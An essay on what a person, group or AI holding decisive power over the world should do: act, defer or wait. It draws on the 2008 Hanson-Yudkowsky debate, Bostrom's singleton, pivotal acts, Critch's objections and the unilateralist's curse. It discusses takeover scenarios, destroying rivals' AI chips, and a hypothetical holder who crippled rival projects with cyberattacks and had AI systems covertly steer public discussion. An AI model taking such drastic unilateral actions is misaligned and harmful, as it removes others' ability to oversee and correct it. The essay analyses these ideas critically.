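# What someone with decisive power over the world should do: act, defer or wait

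## The question and the 2008 exchange behind it

The problem of decisive power concerns what a person, group or machine should do once it has enough power to settle the future of the world alone and nobody can take that power away. Its owner could act at once on their own judgement, ask for advice, pass the decision to somebody else, give the power up, or wait. An unusually sharp version of the question comes from an argument in late 2008 between the bloggers Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of artificial intelligence, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University.

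Decisive power is enough power to settle the world's future against any opposition, and the holder is whoever has it. Writers on AI strategy use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase "decisive strategic advantage" for nearly the same thing. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how foreign governments might view an American lead in AI, defines that advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. The duration matters because someone who could rule the world for only a week would face a different choice.

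In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) used the term "singleton" for a kind of world that a holder of decisive power could create. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. It need not be oppressive or even conspicuous. Bostrom describes a machine that its subjects would hardly notice, because it enforced only a few background conditions and left them to run their own affairs.

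Yudkowsky insisted that having the option of becoming a singleton is different from taking it. The difference is smaller than it looks, because Bostrom defines a singleton by what the top agency is able to do, and a holder who never uses the power still has the ability. Whether such a holder has "taken over the world" is partly a question about words, and some of the 2008 argument was about that question.

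The null action is to leave the world as it is and not use the power. A holder who takes it can still reconsider, unlike one who gives the power up. Lock-in is a decision or state of affairs that later people cannot reverse. The LessWrong post *What is lock in* quotes a looser definition from the researcher Lukas Finnveden, under which a feature of the world is locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. That would cover an arrangement that survived only because everyone liked it, which is much less worrying than one nobody could undo.

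The question arose in discussions of AI because Yudkowsky expected a program that could redesign itself to go quickly from weak to unrivalled in power, so its builders would have to choose its goals beforehand. It also applies to rulers, because a government could end up in the same position. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a country or coalition much stronger than everyone else combined could become the de facto world government, and how AI could help it stay in power.

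### The charge of taking over the world

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a selection of the comments. Most of the argument was about whether one AI could outgrow the rest of the world before anyone reacted, and the moral question came up indirectly.

On 29 November 2008, Hanson warned against treating new technologies as "total tech wars". He argued that any invention makes winners and losers, so anyone can describe it as a war, and that a total war exists as soon as a substantial group believes in it. Yudkowsky answered the next day that some technologies might give one party the option of ruling everyone, whatever people called it, and asked what Hanson would do if that were true. Hanson replied that announcing a plan to build an AI that takes over the world sounded to him like a declaration of war on everyone else. Yudkowsky protested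 that he cooperated with the world every time he shopped at a supermarket.

Hanson objected less to the plan than to Yudkowsky's assumptions, above all the one about speed. If he accepted them, he wrote, "I might well join your coalition". He also agreed that if nobody could prevent all other attempts to build such an AI, the only reasonable strategy was to try to be first, with a machine whose goals its makers knew and had chosen carefully.

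On 9 December, Hanson repeated the charge, describing Yudkowsky's hoped-for machine as "a God to rule us all". Yudkowsky thought this badly unfair. His proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), was for the AI to act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, rather than on its programmers' own politics or tastes. He had a private picture of a good outcome, in which the AI set up better rules for the world and then faded away, but he held that he had no right to program even that into it.

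Hanson answered that a preference for a certain procedure is still somebody's preference, and that many people would see an attempt to impose it as an act of war, however fair its designers thought it. Yudkowsky replied that, by that reasoning, one could call George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy. In his view, a person who divides a pie into equal shares is morally better than one who seizes the whole pie, even though both are doing what they want.

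Hanson was right that choosing the procedure is an exercise of power, and people who never agreed to it may resist. But that does not make all exercises of power alike. Yudkowsky also had a point when he raised a problem with Hanson directly on 15 December. If even the fairest procedure counts as taking over the world, it is hard to say what a holder of decisive power could do that would not count.

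### Unlimited power, already in hand

In a post titled "Not Taking Over the World", Yudkowsky asked Hanson what he would do, so as not to take over the world, if someone walked up and gave him unlimited power. Yudkowsky then added conditions that ruled out most of the easy answers.

The holder already has the power, so they did not have to fight for it and need not justify seizing it. Because the power is also unlimited, they cannot claim that they need to crush enemies, or to watch and restrain people in case of rebellion, and a holder who does so anyway is a tyrant. They also cannot claim that they wanted to help but were unable to. The only remaining excuse for not helping is that one *shouldn't*, and Yudkowsky thought that harder to establish.

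He also assumed that the power was perfectly precise. In ordinary politics, a law that protects everyone's liberty also protects the liberty of some unfortunate man to spend all day giving himself electric shocks, and legislators accept this as a side effect of a good rule. Someone with perfectly precise power could protect everyone's rights except that man's, and so has to decide whether that would be right. Under the same assumption, the makers of an AI could not say that the machine has interests of its own and that they are merely sharing the world with it, because they could have built one with no inner life or interests.

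Finally, Yudkowsky lifted the laws of physics, requiring only that every quantity stay finite. He explained that when he was younger, he had thought a mind should become as intelligent as possible as fast as possible. The idea failed when he imagined endless computing power, because he could always make his mind larger, so "more" was no longer an answer. He had the same worry about population. A holder who creates a quadrillion people must explain why not a quintillion, and eventually what makes a single life worth living.

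These idealisations are useful for finding out what somebody values. They guarantee that the holder's actions will have exactly the intended effects, but they don't specify what the holder should intend. A holder might use the power to become wiser, but would first have to use their existing judgement to decide how far and how fast to alter their own mind.

### Hanson's replies

Hanson answered in the comments with an image from Tolkien. A ring of power sits on a pedestal with a dozen people around it, and whoever takes it first becomes invincible. Hanson said that if no deal were possible and somebody were about to grab the ring, he would take it himself if he thought he would use it better than that person would. He accepted that the others might regard this as an act of war and might well kill him before he reached the pedestal.

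Once he had the ring, he would "think very very carefully about what to do next". Most likely he would first decide whom to ask for advice, and then he would listen to them.

Hanson added that this was a very dramatic story, and that people overestimate how likely such stories are. In his post *Distrusting Drama*, he had listed reasons to doubt a startling claim, including the speaker's incentives and carelessness with evidence. In Yudkowsky's case, he suspected a fondness for new and loosely defined abstractions that lead to exciting conclusions. He had also estimated that for an AI to go from unimportance to world domination in about a week, its capability would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or some sixty doublings. Yudkowsky thought that figure was wrong, and expected some years of slower progress before the rapid growth began.

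Yudkowsky was not satisfied with Hanson's answer about the ring, because he had not asked whether Hanson would take it. "It's already been handed to you", he wrote, and he called taking advice "still something of an evasion". He asked what advice Hanson would give himself and, since Hanson seemed unhappy with Yudkowsky's plan, what he would change.

The first complaint is fair, because Hanson had reintroduced the rivals and answered a question about seizing power, which the stipulations had set aside. The second is less clearly fair. A holder can choose good advisers and listen to them, and this may be better than anything the holder could do alone. But it leaves open what the advisers should say, which is what Yudkowsky wanted to know.

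Hanson answered that he had not meant to express dissatisfaction with the plan. He agreed that someone should work on such plans even if the chance of needing them was rather small, and he approved of Yudkowsky doing so. His objection was that if enough people overestimated the danger, it would draw effort away from other important scenarios, much as he thought global warming, though real, drew too much attention from other future problems.

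So Yudkowsky asked again, this time out of curiosity. If the economist Tyler Cowen, a colleague of Hanson's, acquired the ring and gathered a group of advisers that included Hanson, what specifically would Hanson tell him?

Hanson advised Cowen to make "no sudden moves" and to think very carefully before doing anything. He could not say what he himself would conclude after careful thought, since if he could, he would not need to do the thinking. The printed exchange ends with Hanson asking whether there was really no way to put off thinking about the problem until after it appeared, and saying that having to answer now was "very expensive" for a problem that seemed unlikely. (He first typed "likely", and confirmed the slip when a reader queried it.)

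### Two claims in one reply

In his last comment, Hanson advises whoever holds decisive power to think before acting. He also suggests, in the form of a question, that everyone else leave the problem alone until somebody actually has such power. That suggestion has its own grounds and needs separate treatment.

Hanson's advice to the holder does not depend on how likely the scenario is, because it assumes the power has already arrived. His reasoning is that people cannot know what they would conclude about something until they have worked it out. Hanson's holder keeps the ring, recruits advisers and presumably expects to use it one day, so the advice differs from the null action. Yudkowsky had already objected to the null action on the grounds that declining to act is also a choice.

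The advice to everybody else depends heavily on how likely the problem is to arise. If it probably never will, most of the effort spent on it in advance will be wasted. The advice also assumes that there will be time to think afterwards, which may be true of almost no one except a holder with unlimited power.

Someone can accept either piece of advice and reject the other. A person who wants the holder to go slowly may for that reason want others to start thinking now about what to do, so that the holder does not start from nothing, while someone who thinks the scenario is too remote to prepare for might still believe that a holder should start curing diseases immediately.

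Hanson's suggestion of delay is in some tension with his approval of Yudkowsky's work two comments earlier. He probably wanted a few people to work on the problem and most people to work on other things. He said much the same in a live debate with Yudkowsky in 2011, where he allowed that there was a chance Yudkowsky was right and that somebody ought to be working on the problem. In a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he still favoured waiting for most problems to appear in substantial form, but allowed for exceptions.

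### Large but limited power

Real power has limits, so the excuses that Yudkowsky ruled out can apply again. Someone with power who might still lose can sometimes truthfully say that they had to disarm an opponent. Monitoring other people may be tyranny or self-defence, depending on how dangerous they are. Imprecise tools have side effects, so whoever holds power must again choose between rules that each do some harm.

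Rivals also matter before anyone has decisive power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes an AI-enabled "strategic monopoly" that would upset the nuclear balance and leave other states subject to one state's will. It warns that leaders who see this coming may turn to preventive action. Such governments fear what *Demonstrating Restraint* calls "trampling", in which the leading country uses its advantage to threaten their country's survival. The same paper notes that this advantage would be hard to achieve, because the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. A government could easily think it had decisive power when it did not.

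Hanson had made a similar point in 2008, using the example of a person stepping on an ant. The person may not think of this as war, but is in serious trouble if the ant turns out to be much stronger than it looked. Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about a slower case, in which an AI takes two years to become dominant. Hanson observed that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping such a project secret for two years would be difficult but not unheard of.

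"No sudden moves" is harder advice to follow under these conditions. The owner of the ring can think for a century and still have it, but a government with a two-year lead may have none left after two years of thinking. Anything the government does to protect its lead in the meantime, such as sabotaging a rival's laboratory, is itself a sudden move.

The nearest historical case is the United States after 1945, which for four years was the only country with nuclear weapons. In *Superintelligent takeover*, a magazine article based on a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Ben Walker says "quintessentially human considerations" kept the country from using that lead to create a singleton. He assumes it could have done so, which is doubtful because its stock of bombs was small at first and the Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb.

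## The case for acting on one's own judgement

Yudkowsky's "Not Taking Over the World" starts by arguing that doing nothing with decisive power is a choice like any other. He quotes the AI researcher Peter Norvig: "Refusing to act is like refusing to allow time to pass." Inaction looks safest because it seems to leave the holder responsible for nothing, but a holder who could cure every sick person and declines has decided that those people will stay sick.

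Someone with unlimited power who does not help cannot claim that they were unable to or that they had no choice. They can only argue that helping would be wrong, which is harder to defend than a claim of inability because it needs a moral argument and not just a fact about the world.

Yudkowsky argued this with a puzzle traditionally credited to the Greek philosopher Epicurus. If God wants to prevent evil but can't, he isn't all-powerful. If he can but doesn't want to, he is malevolent. If he both can and wants to, it is hard to see where evil comes from. Someone who receives unlimited power and leaves the world alone is like the God in the second case, who could prevent evil but doesn't want to.

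The comparison is a little unfair to the holder, because the God in the puzzle also knows everything, while a human with unlimited power may be unsure what is worth doing. That uncertainty is a good reason not to redesign human nature, but a poor reason not to eliminate malaria, since hardly anyone doubts that malaria is bad.

Yudkowsky denied only that doing nothing was the best use of the power. He would reluctantly agree that someone had done the right thing if they did nothing because they feared they would otherwise destroy the world. He also accepted that murderers would still be responsible for their murders, and that it stretches ordinary language to say someone took over the world by doing nothing to it.

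Given that concession, the argument depends on how far the holder can trust their own judgement, and no sensible holder can be sure of that. But to justify doing nothing, a holder would have to distrust their judgement about everything, even the smallest and best understood improvements. Most people don't doubt themselves that much, and someone who did might also doubt their decision to do nothing.

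### Harm done and harm allowed

Many philosophers would say that Yudkowsky moves too fast from "the null action is a choice" to "the holder must answer for its results", because they think doing harm is worse than allowing it. Philippa Foot imagined rescuers driving to save five people from drowning. If they pass one other person in danger and don't stop, because stopping would let the five drown, they seem to act rightly. If that person is instead stuck on the road, and the rescuers can reach the five only by running that person over, it seems wrong to go on. In both cases, going on means that one person dies and five live, but the rescuers kill someone only in the second.

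James Rachels argued in 1975 that the difference between killing and letting die does not in itself matter morally. He supported this with a story about two men, each of whom stands to inherit if his young cousin dies. One drowns the boy in the bath. The other goes in meaning to do the same, finds that the boy has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels thought the second man was just as bad as the first.

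Even if Foot is right, her distinction does little to excuse a holder who does nothing. Her rescuers leave one person to die because they can't save everybody, but a holder with unlimited power could save everybody without sacrificing anything. Philosophers who think that doing harm is worse than allowing it usually still accept a duty to pull a drowning child out of a pond when it is easy, and every rescue is that easy for the holder.

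The distinction does limit how the holder may help. Offering a cure to people who want one does little or no harm. Suppressing a religion for the sake of peace, or altering people's desires to make them content, does something to people without their agreement, and on Foot's view a larger benefit to others may not justify it. A holder who accepted her view might use the power a great deal, but mostly for things like medicine.

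Another defence of the null action is that the holder can make up for an omission later, while an act may be permanent. A holder who doesn't cure malaria today can cure it tomorrow, but one who abolishes every government on Earth may be unable to restore them. This is a serious consideration, but some omissions are permanent too. Roughly a hundred people die every minute worldwide, and a holder with any realistic amount of power can't bring them back.

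Under Yudkowsky's own conditions, where the laws of physics don't apply, the holder could presumably revive the dead, but they could also reverse nearly anything they did. The exceptions are acts that change the holder, who may not want to restore their old values after rewriting them and can't take the power back after giving it away. The worry about permanence is therefore a strong reason to avoid these acts, but hardly a reason to avoid others.

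### Would the holder choose this world?

A holder might also prefer the present state of the world simply because they are used to it. In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a way to check for this, using the example of a safe and affordable technique for raising human intelligence. If someone thinks that using it would make the world worse, we ask them whether *lowering* intelligence would make the world better. If they say no to that too, they seem to believe that people are already about as intelligent as they should be, and it would be quite a coincidence if that were true.

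LessWrong's entry on the *reversal test* quotes the argument that if a quantity could take many values and only a few of them can be local optima, it is implausible on its face that the actual value is one of them. Anyone who thinks it is has to give a reason. In the entry's example, people who say that longer lives would be bad should either want shorter ones or explain why the current length is right.

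The null action is hard to defend when a holder applies the test to particular features of the world. Hardly anybody who declined to reduce childhood cancer would want to increase it, and there is no reason to think that the present rate is ideal. But the holder may reply that they have no view about the ideal rate and object only to one person deciding such things for everybody. The test in its usual form doesn't work on this objection to intervening, because a holder who already does nothing can't intervene any less.

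Suppose an unobtrusive machine, like the one Bostrom described in 2005, had been preventing plagues for a thousand years, and somebody had just inherited the controls. Most people in that position would leave it on. If they would also refuse to switch on such a machine in a world without one, they need to explain why the two cases differ.

The holder may be able to justify leaving the old machine running. It has a thousand years of evidence behind it and the new one has none, so starting the new one carries a risk that keeping the old one does not. Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often justify a preference for the status quo, but the philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) argued that they overlooked another way to do so and that their test is useful in fewer situations than they thought. The test works best against a holder who wants to leave things alone but can't say why, since one who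 can name the mistake they are afraid of making has already answered it.

### When somebody else is about to act

The discussion so far has been about a holder with no competitors. If other people are about to destroy the world, the case for acting is much more urgent, because they may do so while the holder waits. Hanson allowed for a milder version of this argument when he said he would take the ring if somebody worse was about to grab it.

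In discussions of AI, this reasoning leads to the idea of a "pivotal act", a single drastic step meant to end the danger that someone else destroys the world. *Pivotal act*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, defines the term more broadly, as an action that will "make a large positive difference a billion years later". It compares developing AI to dealing cards from a deck in which the red aces are good superintelligences and the black aces are disastrous ones. Changing the proportion of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, as would a card that stopped the dealing in humanity's favour. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be well worth doing but would not be pivotal. Even curing cancer would not qualify, because the dealing would go on as before.

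Yudkowsky expects that, at best, there will be three months to two years in which only a few groups have dangerously capable AI. After that, he thinks, so many will have it that one of them will destroy the world unless somebody has already acted to prevent it. He also thinks mild measures would not be enough. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) quotes with approval his argument that keeping everyone else from building such a system takes a lot of power, and that an AI able to do it can't be safe merely because it is weak. His usual example is destroying the specialised chips that AI runs on. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it only to show how drastic the step would have to be.

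The argument holds only if the danger is real, nobody else will deal with it, and the chance to deal with it will pass. If all three are true, waiting amounts to choosing the disaster. Acting need not settle anything else about the future, and it could give other people time to decide.

### Critch's objections

In April 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch published the best-known criticism of this plan, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. He agreed that AI could cause human extinction, and that if the first developers made a safe AI and the world let everybody else carry on, somebody would probably make an unsafe one eventually. But he didn't think this meant the first developers should shut the others down by force. He argued that long before a company had such a powerful system, it would have other surprising capabilities, which it could show to neutral and influential outsiders who could then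 help bring in regulation.

Most of his objections concerned the effects of merely having the plan. A company that intends to disable its competitors has to hire people who are comfortable with a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Other institutions will not trust it. As it grows and its staff changes, its members will start to doubt one another's commitment. Competitors who learn of the plan will fear for their property and perhaps their safety, so they will hurry and take more risks. If the company gets the power, it will feel pressure to use it before anybody can interfere, and people under that pressure tend to act rashly.

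Critch wanted humanity to have some emergency means of shutting down out-of-control AI, but he objected to AI companies planning and building it. Most people would similarly care who handled policing or national defence.

Several readers replied that Critch was too hopeful about institutions. One pointed out that people who favour a pivotal act generally picture a world in which they are worried and most organisations aren't. Telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if they can't persuade the United Nations to care. Critch had said they were committing a fallacy, but this reader thought they were just much more pessimistic than he was about persuading anyone. Another reader doubted the assumption, shared by Critch and his opponents, that something would have to be shut down. This reader thought that if the first powerful AI were safe, its owners might be able to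 protect people from later ones through better defences, deterrence and agreements.

Two months later Critch proposed a "pivotal process" instead of a pivotal act. Many states and companies would each introduce part of a system for detecting and stopping rogue AI, so the world would become safer piece by piece and no single actor would have to impose the change. He admitted that this would be hard to coordinate, but thought it safer and more practical. Yudkowsky asked who would monitor all the computers and what would happen to countries that refused, and said the proposal sounded less frightening than his own because it was vaguer.

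That is a fair criticism, but it doesn't favour the single act. A company acting alone would also need a way to find hidden projects and deal with governments that resisted, and it would have less authority to do either.

In the discussion of Critch's proposal, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, distinguished two meanings of "safer": a policy can be less likely to *cause* a bad outcome or less likely to be *followed* by one. His example was the US Food and Drug Administration, which restricted COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic. This reduced the harm from faulty tests, but the lack of testing did far more harm. This is another case of the difference between doing and allowing, since an institution that considers only the harm it does itself will tolerate a great deal of harm from elsewhere. Bensinger also objected to treating the idea of a drastic act as shameful. If one did prove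 necessary, he wanted people to have thought about it carefully beforehand.

A more general doubt is whether single acts are a good way to make anything safe. A commenter on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a post about how people stretch the term, gave the example of a nuclear power station. Heroic firefighters might save it on a particular day, but most of its safety comes from many layers of ordinary precautions that stop one failure from leading to another. A defender of pivotal acts replied that a general rule about complex systems can't show whether AI is an exception. That is true, but the burden of proof is surely on the person who wants to do something drastic because they think AI is an exception.

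Critch's objections apply mainly to people who are still trying to get decisive power. Someone who already has it, and whom nobody can oppose, doesn't need to worry about starting a race. But the emergency is also less pressing for them, because they could normally stop a dangerous project when they found it and would not have to disable everybody else's in advance. The argument from emergency is strongest for a group with a large but temporary lead, and that group has the most reason to worry about Critch's objections.

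The emergency also justifies only what is needed to end it. Joe Carlsmith, in the essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, asks what else people could do with the power to carry out Yudkowsky's example. They could probably do almost anything, and a good reason to stop a catastrophe would not justify the rest.

### Ten well-meaning actors

Carlsmith describes how a view like Yudkowsky's weakens the case for giving the power to somebody wiser, because whoever holds it can use it to become more intelligent and better informed. Abraham Lincoln may be a better choice for president than an ordinary person, but if both could improve their minds without limit, they would end up equally expert and differ only in their values. Most people trust their own values most. Carlsmith finds this argument worrying and notes that people have long had good reasons to be wary of anybody who seeks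 power.

Everyone who might take the power can reason this way, which causes trouble even if they are all good people. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) studied situations in which each of several actors can, without the others' agreement, do something that affects everyone.

Suppose that ten laboratories could each carry out the same drastic act, which would in fact do more harm than good. They all want what is best for the world, but each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the act would be beneficial. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead. With twenty laboratories, this rises to 88%. In general, if each of *N* actors has a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

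In this example, whoever has the most favourable estimate effectively makes the decision, and that person is likely to have made a large error. This is a problem even though nobody is selfish, reckless or biased towards optimism. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much because everybody else thought the item was worth less.

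The result depends on the errors being independent. If all ten laboratories relied on the same flawed study, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a mistake would fall back towards 10%. Real actors' errors are partly correlated. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released one or two dozen European rabbits in Australia in 1859 to hunt. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

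One remedy is for the actors to share their evidence or decide by vote. If they can't communicate, each can ask whether the act would look good if everybody else had decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how much extra caution this requires in a simple model, where the act's true value and the actors' errors in estimating it follow bell curves of the same width. A single actor should go ahead whenever their estimate is above zero. With two actors, each should act only if their estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations of the error, and with four actors, at least 1.

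One argument against deferring to the majority is that much progress has come from people who ignored it. Bostrom and colleagues' paper on the unilateralist's curse discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have opposed it. The paper admits that history does not clearly favour conformity, and the essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up this admission. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past pressure to conform was so strong that a little extra unilateralism did good. Either may be right, but whistleblowers are a poor guide to decisive power in any case, because Ellsberg's leak left other people free to respond and a use of decisive power might not.

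The curse affects who takes the power. Hanson's rule is that a person should take the ring if they think they would use it better than whoever is about to grab it. If all twelve people around the ring follow this rule, it will tend to go to the person with the highest opinion of themselves or the lowest opinion of the others. Somebody will probably take it even if leaving it alone would be better for everyone.

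The unilateralist's curse matters much less for someone who already holds the power alone. With one actor, *N* is 1 and the chance of a mistake is that person's own 10%. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar point with a deliberately silly rule that lets only the tallest person decide. The rule removes the curse because height has nothing to do with optimism. Yudkowsky's holder, to whom a stranger hands unlimited power, is in the same position as the tallest person. They may still be biased or mistaken, but they weren't selected for being so. Someone who won a race for the power has less reason to assume this about themselves, particularly if others could have entered the race and chose not to.

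The curse can also return after one party has won. If the holder is a group and any member can use the power, the group has the same problem as the ten laboratories. If every member has a veto, the group is instead too likely to reject good acts. Ten members who each have a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good act will block it 65% of the time. A single person also faces some risk, because a holder who reconsiders the same irreversible act every year gets a new chance each year to make the mistake, and needs to make it only once. This risk grows more slowly than it does with ten separate people, because one person's errors from year to year are not independent.

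## The case for waiting: what "no sudden moves" recommends

Someone who follows Hanson's advice to think very carefully before doing anything still expects to act one day, unlike someone who takes the null action. For the first week, an outsider might be unable to tell the two apart, and malaria goes on killing people in both cases. But the person following Hanson's advice is spending the week working out what to do, and has failed if the thinking never leads to action. Someone who leaves the power unused for forty years because the decision frightens them has taken the null action, even if they say they are still deliberating.

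The obvious reason to go slowly is that people in a hurry decide badly. In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and President Kennedy's advisers leaned at first towards bombing them. After several days of argument, Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which left him free to bomb the sites later. His brother Robert, who took part, said that with 24 hours to decide instead of 13 days, they would probably have done something much more aggressive and riskier. None of them knew that Soviet troops on the island already had short-range nuclear weapons. The blockade was dangerous too, so the case supports careful action more than doing nothing. Kennedy had an opponent and very little time, so a holder of decisive power whom nobody can threaten has less excuse for rushing than he did.

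### What counts as a sudden move

Taken literally, "before doing anything" would forbid even asking for advice, which Hanson said he would do first. So he must have meant to allow some moves, but it is hard to say which.

Despite the word "sudden", the speed of a move is not a reliable guide to whether a holder should avoid it, and neither is its size. A holder could change everybody's beliefs so gradually over fifty years that nobody noticed, and at the end there might be no one left who wanted to change them back. Thomas Austin released only a couple of dozen rabbits, and their descendants overran much of Australia. The campaign that eradicated smallpox covered the whole world, and hardly anyone regrets it.

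Reversibility looks more promising, and a comment on Yudkowsky's 2008 post is a good test of it. A reader called Uni suggested that a holder with unlimited power could freeze the world to absolute zero, except for themselves, their computer, and the food and electricity they needed, and then think for as long as they liked. The freeze would be instantaneous and about as large as a move can be, but nobody would die or even notice, and the holder could undo it completely. If the aim is to avoid permanent mistakes, it is hard to think of a better start. Many people would still object to being frozen without their consent, and making the freeze reversible would not resolve that objection.

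Outside such thought experiments, people can reverse a step only if they find out that it was a mistake while there is still time. A step is too fast if it goes ahead before there is enough evidence about its effects, and a large mistake does more damage before anyone can correct it. Suppose a new drug causes a fatal illness ten years after people take it. If the holder gives it to everyone in the first month, it will be too late by the time anybody knows. If the holder gives it to a thousand volunteers and waits, the drug does far less harm.

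A reasonable reading of Hanson's advice is that a move is sudden if its effects could become permanent before the holder can discover that they are bad. Imposing an unchangeable constitution would therefore be sudden even if the holder spent a year drafting it, while distributing a malaria drug overnight would not be if doctors had already used the drug safely for decades.

Unless a holder can freeze the world, it will keep changing while they think. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, technology would advance about twenty years while a holder took two years to think. Other people might fight wars or build new weapons in that time, and some of the results would be permanent. A holder who waits to keep options open may therefore have to intervene to prevent some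 of this.

"No sudden moves" can also be a warning about how others will react, as when people say it to a child near a nervous dog. A holder with unlimited power can ignore others' reactions, but a government with a temporary lead can't. For that government, even a reversible step may be sudden. It could shut down a rival's power grid for an hour, restore it, and still have started a war it couldn't undo.

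### A timetable for the first year

Hanson said very little about how to spend the time gained by waiting. He was right that he couldn't say what he would conclude before he had done the thinking, but he could still have described in some detail how he would do it.

*So you've taken over the world*, an essay in Owen Cotton-Barratt's newsletter *Strange Cities*, goes into much more detail. Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who used to work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, addresses it to the head of an AI project that is a few weeks ahead of its competitors. On the advice of a superhuman AI, this person crippled the other projects with cyberattacks to avoid an estimated 25% chance that everyone would die. They then let their AI systems steer public and private discussion until they had built the robots that now give them control of the world. Cotton-Barratt thinks something has gone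 horribly wrong if anybody is ever in this position, and can't imagine plausible circumstances in which getting there would have been right.

This holder of power is in a worse position than the one Yudkowsky describes. They have already harmed people, they are under great stress, and their ordinary human brain could suffer a stroke tomorrow. Human advisers may be too frightened to be honest, and power may distort the holder's own thinking. The AI has been superb at technology and strategy, but that is weak evidence that the holder should trust it on questions of right and wrong, because its training may not have made it good at them.

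The holder's stress and confusion are reasons to put off decisions, but the danger that one person's illness could ruin everything is a reason to act today. Cotton-Barratt therefore sorts the tasks by urgency.

On the first day, the holder should have AI systems find out what else in the world needs watching. The holder should also choose a council of people they greatly admire, write it a short constitution, and arrange for it to take charge in a month unless the holder has changed the plan. The month allows time to reconsider, which makes this a less sudden move than it sounds. A holder who does nothing during that month will lose the power, whereas doing nothing would usually mean keeping it. The arrangement protects better against a stroke than against madness, since a holder who had gone mad could still cancel it.

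The first week includes medical research, which AI would automate, and a minimal effort to reduce violent conflict. The research is easy to defend, because people are dying in the meantime and few of them would object to a cure. The peacemaking is more doubtful, and it fits the rest of Cotton-Barratt's advice less well than any other step in the timetable. He suggests well-placed messages and hacking, and possibly drones if the holder is confident that they won't make the fighting worse. But an exhausted person in their first week of ruling the world may easily be confident and wrong about that, and nobody can reverse a death in a drone strike.

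By the end of the month, the holder should have guaranteed important rights to people and organisations, told the world honestly what has happened, and drawn up a better plan for interim government. This plan should still work if the holder goes mad, and should lead gradually to a government that nearly all sensible people are happy with. During the first year, the holder should give everyone access to superhuman AI advice and start trying to become wiser. There should also be serious research into how to make more advanced AI safely, and Cotton-Barratt would rather go slowly than build it without being very confident that it is safe.

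The first year leaves open what human beings should become, how many there should be and who should own the rest of the universe. The urgent tasks are either things that hardly anyone would dispute, like curing diseases, or protection against the holder's own failure. Cotton-Barratt doesn't think the holder can put off the rest indefinitely without doing harm. Giving up the power in a rush risks mistakes that many people would regret, but he thinks that taking it has already harmed people and that each further day of holding it adds to the harm.

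### Commitments with a release valve

Cotton-Barratt wants the holder to avoid long-term commitments unless they are urgent. Where one is unavoidable, he wants a "release valve", a way to undo it if it later becomes clear, for instance to a large majority of people, that it was a mistake. The holder will have to make some of these commitments in the first month, when they understand the situation least, so at least a few will probably turn out badly.

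The United States has been able to amend its constitution since its founding. It banned alcoholic drink by amendment in 1919, and repealed the ban by another amendment in 1933, after enough people had come to think it was a mistake. If the constitution could not have been amended again, the country would have had to live with the ban or break its own highest law.

This seems to conflict with another of Cotton-Barratt's principles. He wants some people to be so secure that the holder could not destroy them even in a rage, because otherwise they won't dare to tell the holder anything unwelcome. A guarantee like that is worthless if the holder can withdraw it. The conflict mostly disappears if only a large majority of the public can open the valve, because the promise then binds the holder but not humanity as a whole.

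That still leaves the majority free to do harm. Germany's 1949 constitution, written after the Nazi dictatorship, bars any amendment to its protection of human dignity because its drafters feared what a future majority might want. They may well have been right, and if so, a majority should not be able to undo some commitments. A holder of decisive power could reasonably make a few basic protections for individuals permanent and insist that a majority be able to undo everything else.

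The valve also depends on people being able to recognise a mistake. Cotton-Barratt's holder won control partly by steering what people said to each other. If the steering continues, the public may never think anything has gone wrong, and that alone would keep the valve shut. So the holder would have to stop steering them before a majority's approval could count for much.

### The smallest safe step

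Long after the 2008 exchange, a reader named Douglas Reay proposed a simpler rule in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. The holder of power can look for the smallest step with the lowest risk of not improving the present situation, take it, and then look for another. That way they don't have to decide all at once what to turn the universe into. Reay's example was Google's search engine, which made people better informed without, as far as Reay could see, making them less human or compassionate.

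The rule excludes doing nothing, because leaving things as they are never improves them. It also lets the holder of power learn from each step before taking the next, which Hanson's advice to think first does not do by itself.

Another reader, wedrifid, pointed out that Reay had conflated small steps with safe ones. Small steps are often safe, but the holder wants safety and should take a large step if it is safer. Reay replied that this would be fine for somebody good at judging risk, but an ordinary person might persuade themselves that the safest request was to be given godlike wisdom immediately. A separate rule in favour of small steps would protect them from that. Reay then reworded the rule so that the holder would find the smallest steps that still achieve something and choose the least risky of those.

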